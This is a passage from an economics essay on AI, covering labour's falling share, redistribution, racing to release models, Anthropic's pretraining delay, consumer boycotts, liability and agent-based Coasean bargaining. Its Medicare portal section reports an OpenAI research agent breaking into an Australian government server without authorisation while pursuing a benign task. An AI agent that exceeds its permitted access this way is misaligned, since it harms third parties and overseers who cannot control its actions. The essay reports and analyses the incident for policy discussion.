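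Nobody knows precisely how unequal spending already is. Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reports a Moody's Analytics estimate that the top tenth of earners accounted for 49.2 percent of American consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. In the official household survey, their share was 22.9 percent in 2024, slightly lower than ten years earlier. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), both sets of figures are almost certainly wrong.

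### A hundred people before and after automation

Suppose ninety people live on wages and ten own all the capital. The wage earners spend all their income, while the owners spend half of theirs and invest the rest. Total income is at first $1,000, and labour receives 60 percent of it. AI then triples total income but cuts labour's share to 20 percent.

| | Before | After, no transfers | After, half of owners' income transferred |
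|---|---|---|---|
| Wage earners' income | $600 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Owners' income | $400 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| Wage earners' consumer spending | $600 | $600 | $1,800 |
| Owners' consumer spending | $200 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Wage earners' share of consumer spending | 75% | 33% | 75% |
| Owner's spending compared with a wage earner's | 3 times | 18 times | 3 times |

Without transfers, wage earners have as much money as before, but their share of consumer spending falls from three-quarters to one-third. Investment by owners rises from 20 to 40 percent of the economy, so firms also make more equipment for other firms and less for households.

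This loss of influence would matter little for many goods, because a baker can still profit from selling bread to people who have $600 between them. It matters more when everybody shares one product. In the earlier example of a hundred users, the ten rich users already outbid the ninety poor ones. If the rich users became six times as wealthy, as owners do here, they would offer about $1,200 instead of $200, and the provider would have even less reason to choose the default that the ninety want. The loss also matters more when people compete for something scarce. If owners want electricity for data centres, they can push up its price until $600 buys much less than it used to.

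Transferring half the owners' income would restore the original shares, but the former wage earners would then get two-thirds of their income from the state.

### Trade, antitrust and AI participants

Goldstein and Salib concede that wealth and welfare can diverge, but they think liberal democracies can correct this through taxes and transfers. According to a summary of their interview with the research group Forethought, they consider inequality "a comparatively boring problem with a known solution".

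Goldstein and Salib compare today's fears about AI wealth to Marx's predictions about industrial capitalism. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets now. They argue that trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and that an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. If a firm still has too much power, a democracy can break it up, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

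This is a good reply to worries about monopoly, but a weaker one to worries about demand. An owner who sells an asset at the market price gives up control of it but keeps the money, so trade can end a monopoly while leaving wealth as unequal as before. Today's human owners could also lose power to AI systems if those systems become the new entrepreneurs. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs in the Industrial Revolution, despite starting from a strong position.

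Goldstein and Salib treat externalities as failures of bargaining. If making deals cost nothing, people who breathe the air could negotiate with polluters until pollution reached an efficient level. They expect AI to make deals cheaper and harms easier to measure and tax. They also argue that most harms are local, while some benefits, such as scientific discoveries, can reach everyone. But making deals cheaper doesn't give poor people money to bargain with. If a data centre has the legal right to make noise, its neighbours can buy quiet only if they have enough money.

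AI systems may participate in future markets. Goldstein and Salib say that if an AI faithfully serves one person, the law can punish that person when the AI behaves badly, and the main change is that rich people can deploy more labour. AI systems with goals of their own would need legal rights and duties. Markets might then serve both human and AI consumers, which Goldstein and Salib regard mostly as a matter of implementation. Kulveit and colleagues see this as part of the danger, because the more AI systems spend, the less of the economy serves people. The disagreement depends partly on whether AI systems have well-being that ought to count, a question Goldstein and Salib leave open.

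Goldstein and Salib worry more about AI systems in elections. A company could produce AI voters cheaply and tune their political views, so under a rule of one vote per AI, "whoever could buy the most compute would get the most votes". Elections would then be weighted by wealth too, and voters could no longer be expected to correct the market. As possible safeguards, they suggest denying the vote to AI systems that merely serve a particular person, or capping the share of votes that AI systems can cast. They would put many such rules in the constitution, where an ordinary majority couldn't change them.

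### Would states that need fewer workers still redistribute?

Goldstein and Salib's main reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that voters don't want to starve. If AI displaced most workers, most voters would want transfers, and large enough transfers would keep those voters the economy's main customers. The last column of the table shows how this could work.

Kulveit and colleagues respond that redistribution only shifts the problem from the economy to the state. Governments now need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so they have reasons to educate them and listen to them. A government funded by AI profits would have fewer such reasons, and its citizens would depend on its payments. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a *rentier state*, one funded largely by income such as oil revenue, which can therefore ignore much of its population.

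Goldstein and Salib reject the comparison with rentier states. In the theory of rentier states, the money comes from abroad and the government needs only a few people to help collect it, as when a Gulf state sells its own oil. They argue that if citizens own the AI systems, the state still needs those citizens to run them and pay tax. They add that Norway has great oil wealth and a responsive government.

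They are right about the definition, but this helps ordinary people only if ordinary people own much of the AI. In 2023 the wealthiest tenth of Americans owned 93 percent of the public stock held by American households, and the bottom half owned 1 percent. A state that taxed AI companies with similar owners would depend on the cooperation of relatively few people. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would spread ownership, so the state would again depend on many citizens. This could work if redistribution started early, while workers could still strike and the state still needed their taxes. It would be much harder to start after wages had collapsed.

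Their other argument relies on elections and doesn't require citizens to be productive. A dictator can stay in power by paying off a small group of supporters. A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, so it is cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as infrastructure, than to pay off supporters individually. Even if one private company owned all the AI, a leader could win votes by taxing, regulating or expropriating it.

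This argument assumes that elections continue and that losers respect the results. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model in which the rich accept democracy because the poor might otherwise revolt. Temporary transfers wouldn't satisfy the poor, since the rich could cancel them once the danger had passed, whereas the right to vote is hard to take away. But if AI systems ran the police and the army, a revolt might have no chance, and no soldier could refuse an order to stop it. Goldstein and Salib reply that new technology may also give citizens more powerful weapons, and that AI soldiers with their own goals might demand something from their leaders. The first possibility is itself frightening, and the second would protect AI systems more than people. Forethought also acknowledges, in its summary of the interview, that loyal AI officials and soldiers could make autocracy more competitive, because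 an autocrat would no longer need a coalition of human supporters.

Norway's example suggests that redistribution can survive when a state depends less on taxing ordinary workers, but it doesn't show what happens when the state can also enforce its orders without human police or soldiers. Control of the police and army is therefore at least as important as the source of tax revenue.

Existing democracies also give mixed evidence about how much they would redistribute. Goldstein and Salib note that top earners in liberal societies have long faced high marginal tax rates. But rich countries generally tax dividends and capital gains at lower effective rates than wages, and after automation most income would come from capital. Krugman says America's low taxes on capital both result from and reinforce the power of a tiny elite. Displaced workers in other countries, such as Nigeria, also couldn't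 vote for a tax on an American AI company.

### Who would own the capital

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that inequality from saving has corrected itself in the past. Workers have only two hands, so a third hammer is worth less than the first two. As rich people invested in more equipment, the return on it fell and the workers who could use it became more valuable. Under full automation, robots could use the hammers, so this correction would stop and owners' share of income would rise towards 100 percent.

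Ownership would also become more concentrated, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Some of the fastest-growing AI companies are private, and most small investors can't buy their shares. Privately held firms owned 19 percent of American corporate capital when Trammell and Patel wrote, up from 8 percent in 2000. New entrepreneurs have often become richer than established owners, but this would happen less once those owners had AI systems that did the work of entrepreneurs. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Without international cooperation, owners could quickly move new investment to countries with lower taxes.

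Brian Albrecht, chief economist of the International Center for Law & Economics, doubts both the forecast and the remedy. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share can reach zero only in extreme cases, where either machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital grows faster than labour forever. Capital can grow that way only if the return on new equipment always exceeds what savers demand plus the value that old equipment loses. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want another 3 percent, each new investment must earn at least 33 percent, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes this harder because last year's chips become obsolete.

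Albrecht also thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers during the transition. Suppose savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax and the government takes half of all returns. Investments must then earn 8 percent before tax, so nobody funds those that would earn 5 or 6 percent. Workers end up with less equipment and lower wages. A global tax wouldn't prevent this, because people could still save less.

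His criticism of the tax is stronger than his reassurance about labour's share. He allows that capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent, and in the example above, 80 percent would reduce wage earners' share of consumer spending to a third. The theoretical paper *Uneven Growth* likewise finds that automation can raise returns to wealth while wages at the bottom stagnate, without assuming that labour disappears. A tax on consumption might avoid some of the damage Albrecht describes. Trammell and Patel later added that, in a fully automated economy, a flat consumption tax paid out equally to everyone would not discourage saving. It would let ordinary people buy more, but ownership and decisions about what to build would stay with a few people.

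### What would count as evidence

A falling labour share is compatible with both views, since Goldstein and Salib accept that it may happen, so ordinary people's income after taxes and transfers would be better evidence. If the typical household's income by that measure kept pace with the economy while labour's share kept falling, that would support Goldstein and Salib. Higher taxes on capital and a rising share of stock owned by the poorer half would support them further. If those household incomes fell behind in one democracy after another, even as voters asked for more redistribution, that would support Kulveit and colleagues.

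A few years of rising wages would be only weak evidence against the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues. In a simple model they present, wages rise while AI still needs human help and collapse shortly before full automation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions these systems make. Growth in either would support the forecast more directly, especially if energy and land also became less affordable for ordinary households.

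Albrecht disagrees with Trammell and Patel about returns on capital. If returns stay high as robots and data centres multiply, capital may be able to grow without more workers. If returns fall, or hardware becomes obsolete so quickly that owners can barely recover its cost, Albrecht's prediction that labour will keep a share of income becomes more plausible.

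## Harm to people who are not customers: the race to release and consumer protest

Even if everyone had the same income, AI companies would have little reason to avoid harming people who buy nothing from them. A market can give every buyer what they want while much of the harm falls on other people. Competition can make this worse, because a company that spends longer on safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies complained about this pressure, and one company slowed down despite it.

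### Two companies and a release date

Alder and Birch, two invented companies, have each trained a new model. Each can release it now or spend three months testing it first. If both choose the same date, they split the market and earn $50 million each. If only one releases early, it earns $70 million and the other earns $30 million. Each early release is worth $10 million to customers because they get the product sooner.

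Each early release also adds a risk, such as criminals using the untested model to break into hospital computers. Multiplying the chance of such an attack by the damage gives an expected cost of $60 million. The company that released the model bears $5 million of this, and its rival bears another $5 million because a scandal hurts the whole industry. Hospitals and patients who bought nothing from either company bear the other $50 million.

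| Choices | Alder | Birch | Customers | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $50m | $50m | 0 | 0 | $100m |
| Only Alder releases early | $65m | $25m | $10m | −$50m | $50m |
| Only Birch releases early | $25m | $65m | $10m | −$50m | $50m |
| Both release early | $40m | $40m | $20m | −$100m | 0 |

Whatever Birch does, Alder makes $15 million more by releasing early. It makes $65 million instead of $50 million if Birch waits, and $40 million instead of $25 million if Birch doesn't. Birch is in the same position, so both release early. The customers are pleased, and the outsiders lose $100 million. Each company would also have made $10 million more if both had waited, but neither gains by waiting alone.

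Outsiders can also gain from a quick release. If a model speeds up medical research, patients who never subscribe to it may benefit from getting it early, and companies then have too little reason to hurry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also argues there that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and that companies must slow down. The two-company example fits only releases whose added risk to outsiders is larger than their benefits.

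Many people inside the industry think it does fit. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone's automated AI research together, but didn't ask their own employers to stop. Alder and Birch would sign something similar, since each would rather have a rule that binds both companies than the outcome they reach without one.

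### Why one company's delay buys little

Four months later Anthropic did slow down alone, though only slightly. Amodei disclosed in an essay that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it started, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

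Anthropic's six-week delay appears to slow the field as a whole by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect using its model of AI progress. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week would be only a sixth of the time Anthropic gave up.

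Much of the gap arises inside Anthropic. The company postponed one training run but kept doing research, so when the run starts in January it can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime. Competition is another reason for the gap. If a danger begins as soon as any company has a certain capability, a delay by any company other than the fastest doesn't change the date. In the two-company example, Alder's restraint still spares outsiders half the damage, because each release does separate harm. But if criminals needed only one untested model to do the full $100 million of damage, and Birch released early, Alder would give up $15 million by waiting without protecting anyone.

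Anthropic said the delay was meant to make one model safer and harder to steal. It may achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date, so it would be unfair to judge the delay only by the number of days it adds. In a reply to StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

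Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. This promise may matter more than the pretraining delay, which happens only once, because the wait would recur with every such model. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if the policy stayed in force throughout the period of fastest progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on the whole industry. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these estimates have wide uncertainty.

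In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock note that Amodei's September essay hoped for "an extra year or two", far more than four months. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

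These critics disagree with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reaching very low risk would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary and that the United States should pause now to help get one. If Lifland is right about the time, the problem of Alder and Birch would recur between countries even if a law bound every American company.

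Amodei's reply, which he calls the "Race to the Top", relies on market forces. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says customers sometimes have a similar influence. He also admits that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his strategy works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up the whole field.

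In the example, this would work if an early release cost Alder more than $15 million in lost recruits. That is plausible while a few hundred researchers are worth fortunes to their employers. But the mechanism depends on employees whom companies can't easily replace, and the companies are trying to automate AI research. Amodei is also an interested party, and he gives no example of a practice expensive enough to make a company lose its lead.

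### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent harmed people who had no agreement with its developer, although the damage seems to have been small. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

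Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access.

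OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent and three months after the breach. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) confirms that the agent took both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

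Whether or not they used ChatGPT, Australian taxpayers had to pay the costs, which included work by the agency's security staff, a government taskforce and a rapid review. They also benefited, because the agency learned about a security hole that a criminal might have found first. The benefit would have been larger if OpenAI had reported the hole in June, or at least in August.

The breach also shows a limit of the release example, because the harm came from OpenAI's own use of an unreleased agent. OpenAI wasn't selling the agent, so no customer could have rejected it as unsafe, and longer testing before release wouldn't necessarily have helped. Customers also couldn't have punished OpenAI for the breach over the summer, because they didn't know about it.

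### Whether buyers will act for strangers

Defenders of markets can answer that customers care about other people and boycott companies that treat them badly, so harm to strangers can reduce profits even if the strangers buy nothing. Alder would wait if a boycott over an early release would cost it more than $15 million in profit.

Economists have long had a reason to expect too little consumer protest. Suppose a million subscribers would each give up $50 to have their provider test its models for longer, and the provider would agree if 100,000 of them left. Leaving means losing saved chats and learning a new product, which is about $10 worth of trouble for each person. A successful protest would therefore involve $1 million worth of trouble and bring subscribers a benefit worth $50 million. But one subscriber who leaves alone raises the chance of success by perhaps 1 in 100,000, which is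 worth a twentieth of a cent to her, so she stays and her continued payment looks like approval.

If she voted on the same question, her ballot would be just as unlikely to decide the result, but she would give up no more by voting for longer testing than by voting against it. This is why Buchanan's voter could support prohibition and still visit a bootlegger. A subscription also bundles many things together, so someone who keeps a chatbot because it writes good code reveals nothing about what she thinks of the company's security. Only customers can cancel, so a protest still gives no direct influence to a patient whose hospital can't afford the product.

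Some consumer choices overstate concern. Downloading a free app to make a point takes almost no effort, and the person may never open it again. People also act on conscience without calculating the odds that it will make a difference, as they do when they vote. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 provided some evidence of how strong these motives are in practice.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the switchers

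Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. About 830,000 people paying for a $20-a-month subscription would spend that much in a year. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human control. The people those limits protect were not parties to the contract.

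The government's deadline passed on 27 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would also restrict military contractors' use of Claude. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. As with Alder and Birch, one company's refusal gave a rival an opportunity, although OpenAI said its agreement had similar limits. An ordinary buyer can switch suppliers but can't order other buyers to do the same, so the dispute was partly about state power and isn't a clean test of how a market behaves.

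Consumers reacted quickly, and Claude reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps the next day. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day. Organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that more than a million people had taken part, but their count included people who had only signed up or shared a message.

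This is weak evidence of lasting change. A 295 percent rise means nearly four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but its importance depends on the starting level. If one user in 10,000 normally deletes the app each day, about four in 10,000 did so that Saturday. People who delete an app may keep using the website or reinstall the app a week later, and a chart position measures new downloads, not paying customers. Some of the newcomers were probably curious about a company in the news. ChatGPT also kept growing despite the protest. To measure switching, researchers would need to follow individual subscribers for several months and see who cancelled, where they went and who returned.

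The protest may still have influenced OpenAI's conduct. Within days the company added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans to its agreement, and Altman conceded that it had rushed the deal. Employees and journalists were also criticising the company, so it is hard to tell how much the cancellations mattered. Consumers did not change the government's position. Anthropic sued, and by April a judge in California had temporarily blocked the government's measures, while an appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend a related designation.

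These events were unusually well suited to a boycott. Two famous companies had taken visibly different positions on the same day, the issue was easy to explain, and the alternative was free and about as good. None of this was true of the Medicare breach. Customers learned of it three months late and would have struggled to know whether another company's agents were any safer.

### Putting the harm into the price

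Governments can make companies account for harm to outsiders, without relying on customers' sympathy, with a *Pigouvian tax*. This tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is equal to the harm that an activity does to people outside the transaction. Suppose Alder and Birch must each pay $50 million if they release early. If Birch waits, Alder makes $15 million by releasing early (65 − 50) and $50 million by waiting. If Birch releases early, Alder loses $10 million by also releasing early (40 − 50) and makes $25 million by waiting. Alder does better by waiting in both cases, and so does Birch, so both companies wait.

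A charge of $16 million would have the same effect here, but the government rarely knows how much a company gains from haste, which is a reason to set the charge at the full harm. A company will then still release early if it gains more than the damage, and the government can use the money to compensate the victims. The company may pass some of the charge on to its customers, which would come to $50 each if it had a million of them. Buyers then take the harm into account when they compare prices, even if they have never heard of the hospitals.

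The harm from releasing a model is hard to estimate in advance. Lifland says of a related proposal, to let the government block dangerous models, that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgements. A tax on risky releases would require an even more precise estimate, in money, for each model. In theory, outsiders could instead pay the companies to wait, as the economist Ronald Coase suggested, but millions of people who don't yet know that they will be victims can't easily make such a deal.

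Liability avoids much of this problem because a court sets the sum after the harm has happened. The company or its insurer has to estimate the risk beforehand, and the company usually knows more about its own model than the government does. This works only if victims win often enough. If they can identify the responsible company and prove their case one time in four, Alder expects to pay a quarter of $50 million, or $12.5 million. That is less than the $15 million it gains from an early release, so it doesn't wait. If victims won half the time, Alder would expect to pay $25 million and would wait. Courts could correct for a low success rate by awarding more than the damage in the cases that succeed.

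Several members of Congress want to make such claims easier. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a CLAIM Act to help third parties sue AI developers. The SAFE AI Act goes further in other respects, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to an outline released on 19 November by its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an "ambitious liability regime" that would make developers pay for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

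The act was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, with one Republican supporter. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the current pace of AI development, several generations of models could appear before then.

The Medicare breach resembles what the clause is meant to cover, since OpenAI had asked its agent to research medical spending, not to break into a server. It is unclear whether an Australian agency could use the American law. The damages would probably be small, because the agent seems to have taken nothing of great value. Under liability, a developer pays little if its agent breaks into a health system and happens to do little damage, even if the same behaviour could easily have been disastrous. A tax or fine on the unsafe practice would make the company pay for the risk whether or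 not harm resulted.

Liability deters the largest harms least, because a developer can't pay more than it has. A disaster that costs ten times its assets is no worse for the developer than one that just bankrupts it. In other dangerous industries, governments deal with this by requiring insurance or inspecting safety in advance. The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers follow the same reasoning, since they would let officials stop a model before it caused a loss that anyone could sue over.

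The word "unintended" also limits the clause. The developer would have to pay if an agent hacked a server while trying to answer a harmless question, because its operator didn't intend the hack. But if a government buys a model to watch its citizens and the model works as intended, the clause wouldn't apply. That surveillance would be left to other laws and to the terms on which companies are willing to sell.

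## Repairing the market: bargaining by AI agents and equal budgets

Millions of strangers who wanted to pay an AI company to delay a risky release would have to find one another, agree on who pays what and enforce the deal. Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that AI agents could one day do this kind of work for almost nothing. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. His proposal mainly addresses harm to people outside a transaction. To address unequal wealth, *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), also at Google DeepMind, suggests giving every person's agent the same amount of a special currency.

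### Coase's theorem

Krier builds on Ronald Coase's work. Economists before Coase generally wanted to tax a smoky factory, make it pay damages or keep it away from houses. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that protecting the neighbours from the smoke also harms the factory. He thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and that the two sides would do this themselves if bargaining cost nothing.

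His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another three tons a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, that steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of the steer, and he gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3, so the law determines who pays whom but not how many cattle graze.

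In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) separates two claims. The first is that if people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the legal right. The second is that they will reach the same outcome in either case, which also requires that wealth not limit what they can offer for the things they value and that their utility functions meet a technical condition. A rancher and a farmer who both judge outcomes by profit come close to meeting the wealth requirement, but a family with little money does not.

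Coase knew that bargaining has costs, and according to Medema, he used the costless case as a convenient fiction to attack the usual argument for taxes. In *AI at Your Side*, Galiani adds a bargaining cost to a version of the cattle example. Cutting the herd from five steers to three would save $150, but reaching a deal would cost $200. If the rancher is liable for crop damage, he cuts the herd without a deal, because he would otherwise have to pay for the damage. If he isn't liable, the farmer would have to pay him to cut it, and reaching that deal would cost more than the cut saves, so the herd stays at five. When bargaining is expensive, the law therefore affects how much harm occurs as well as who pays for it.

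### A fee for every truck

Krier hopes that agents will bring the cost of making a deal close to zero. In one of his examples, your agent knows that you have a child with asthma and announces a price for driving a diesel truck down your street. The truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty households live on the street and a detour would cost the delivery company $4. Nineteen households would put up with the fumes for 10 cents per truck, and the family of the child with asthma wants $3. Together their agents ask for $4.90, so the truck takes the detour. When the child is away, the family also asks for 10 cents, the total falls to $2, and the truck pays and drives through. A ban on diesel would force a $4 detour on those days to prevent $2 worth of annoyance. If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the quickest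 route to hospital, Krier expects everyone's agent to drop the price to zero or below.

One household could wreck the arrangement by demanding $50. For larger disputes, such as a developer who needs a whole neighbourhood's consent, Krier suggests a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software combines these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that inflating your figure can't increase your payment and may make the deal fail. That is true of most members, but not of the owner with the highest figure, which sets the price. If nine owners would accept $10,000 and the tenth would accept no less than $30,000, the lowest price everyone will accept is $30,000. The tenth owner can raise it to $35,000 by lying, if he guesses correctly that the developer will still pay.

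Krier would also tax people on the prices they claim. An owner who claimed a home was worth $10 million to block a project would pay tax on $10 million. This would discourage bluffing, though a rich owner could afford to bluff for longer.

### Who starts with the right

The truck example assumes that the residents own the right to clean air. Suppose instead that the company may drive wherever it likes, so the residents have to pay it $4 to take the detour. Nineteen households will still offer 10 cents each. If the remaining family can offer the full $3, the residents can raise up to $4.90 and the truck takes the detour, just as before. But with ten trucks a day, $3 per truck comes to almost $11,000 a year. If the family can spare only $1 per truck, the residents can raise only $2.90 and the truck drives past the child's window.

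Krier concedes this point. He writes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. People also tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to acquire it. He therefore calls the starting allocation of rights a constitutional choice, and he would begin with existing legal rights and let democratic politics change them. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, he imagines an 11 p.m. noise curfew that only transfers the right from a party's host to the neighbours. Neighbours who wanted quiet would have to pay the host before 11, and the host would have to pay them after that.

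Owning the right doesn't give poor people equal weight either. Krier complains that a polluter is more likely to build in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even when the social cost is higher in the favela. He hopes that agents could instantly unite 10,000 residents into a bargaining bloc. The residents would then get compensation, which they rarely do today. But if each of them would accept $200, the bloc's price would be $2 million. The factory would still go to the favela, because 1,000 Hamptons residents who want $20,000 each would charge $20 million.

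To let poor people take part, Krier suggests "agent vouchers" modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, or publicly funded agents that work like public defenders. He would subsidise decisions about health, education and politics but not arguments over parking. Alternatively, everyone could get a base allocation of computing credits to spend as they like, so officials wouldn't have to decide what counts as essential. He thinks a mixture might work best.

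Vouchers would give the family with the asthmatic child a competent agent, but the family would still have $1 to offer rather than $3. A base allocation of credits would close that gap only if delivery companies accepted the credits as payment, and it would then be much like giving people money.

### Where bargaining stops

Krier wants agents to negotiate some decisions with equal votes instead of money, which he considers essential for "community values like neighborhood character". Yet in his own example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building pays the neighbours for their consent, even though the dispute is about the neighbourhood's character. It is evidently hard to decide which disputes to settle by votes and which by money, and a society's choice will change who wins some of them.

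Krier also excludes catastrophic risks from the bargaining. Someone who intends to release a pathogen won't negotiate with the victims' agents, and he doesn't think a threat to civilisation can have a price. He leaves the state to forbid such acts and run the courts that enforce agents' contracts. A reader commenting on the essay at its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and then bribe the enforcers. An agent can also skip the bargaining, as OpenAI's did when it broke into the Medicare portal.

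Some harms are too indirect for the obvious parties to bargain over. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, so one firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales. A worker's agent might negotiate a better deal with her employer, but the deal won't account for those lost sales because neither she nor her employer bears them. The other firms could pay the employer to keep her, but very many firms would have to join together, and each would prefer to let the rest pay.

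*The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes an old objection that bargaining among three or more parties may never settle. Suppose any two of three companies can earn $90 by cooperating, and all three together can earn $120. If they split the $120 equally, each gets $40, so two of them can do better by leaving and taking $45 each. The company left out can then offer one of them $50 of the $90 that the pair would earn, and the cycle can continue forever. Coase said that such examples had not changed his views. Krier expects agents to settle on stable deals because constant renegotiation uses up computing power, but his proposal depends on negotiation using little of it.

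### When everyone has an agent

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, share much of Krier's optimism. They expect agents to reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and enforcing contracts, and to help people avoid, for example, phone contracts that don't suit their usage. But they warn that markets can get worse even if each person is right to use an agent. When an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, people apply for far more jobs, and employers struggle to find the right candidate. Applying also stops being a sign of real interest, because it takes so little effort. Sellers may respond to well-informed agents by making their prices more confusing. Many economists predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

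The truck fee has a similar weakness, because any family can claim that a child has asthma. A medical certificate could verify the asthma, but nobody can certify that the family would accept $3 and not $2. De Loera describes the same difficulty with a friend's occasional cigarettes in *Can Coase or Pigou stop my friend from smoking?* The two agree that the smoking harms De Loera and want an efficient solution, but neither can credibly give the other the information needed to find one.

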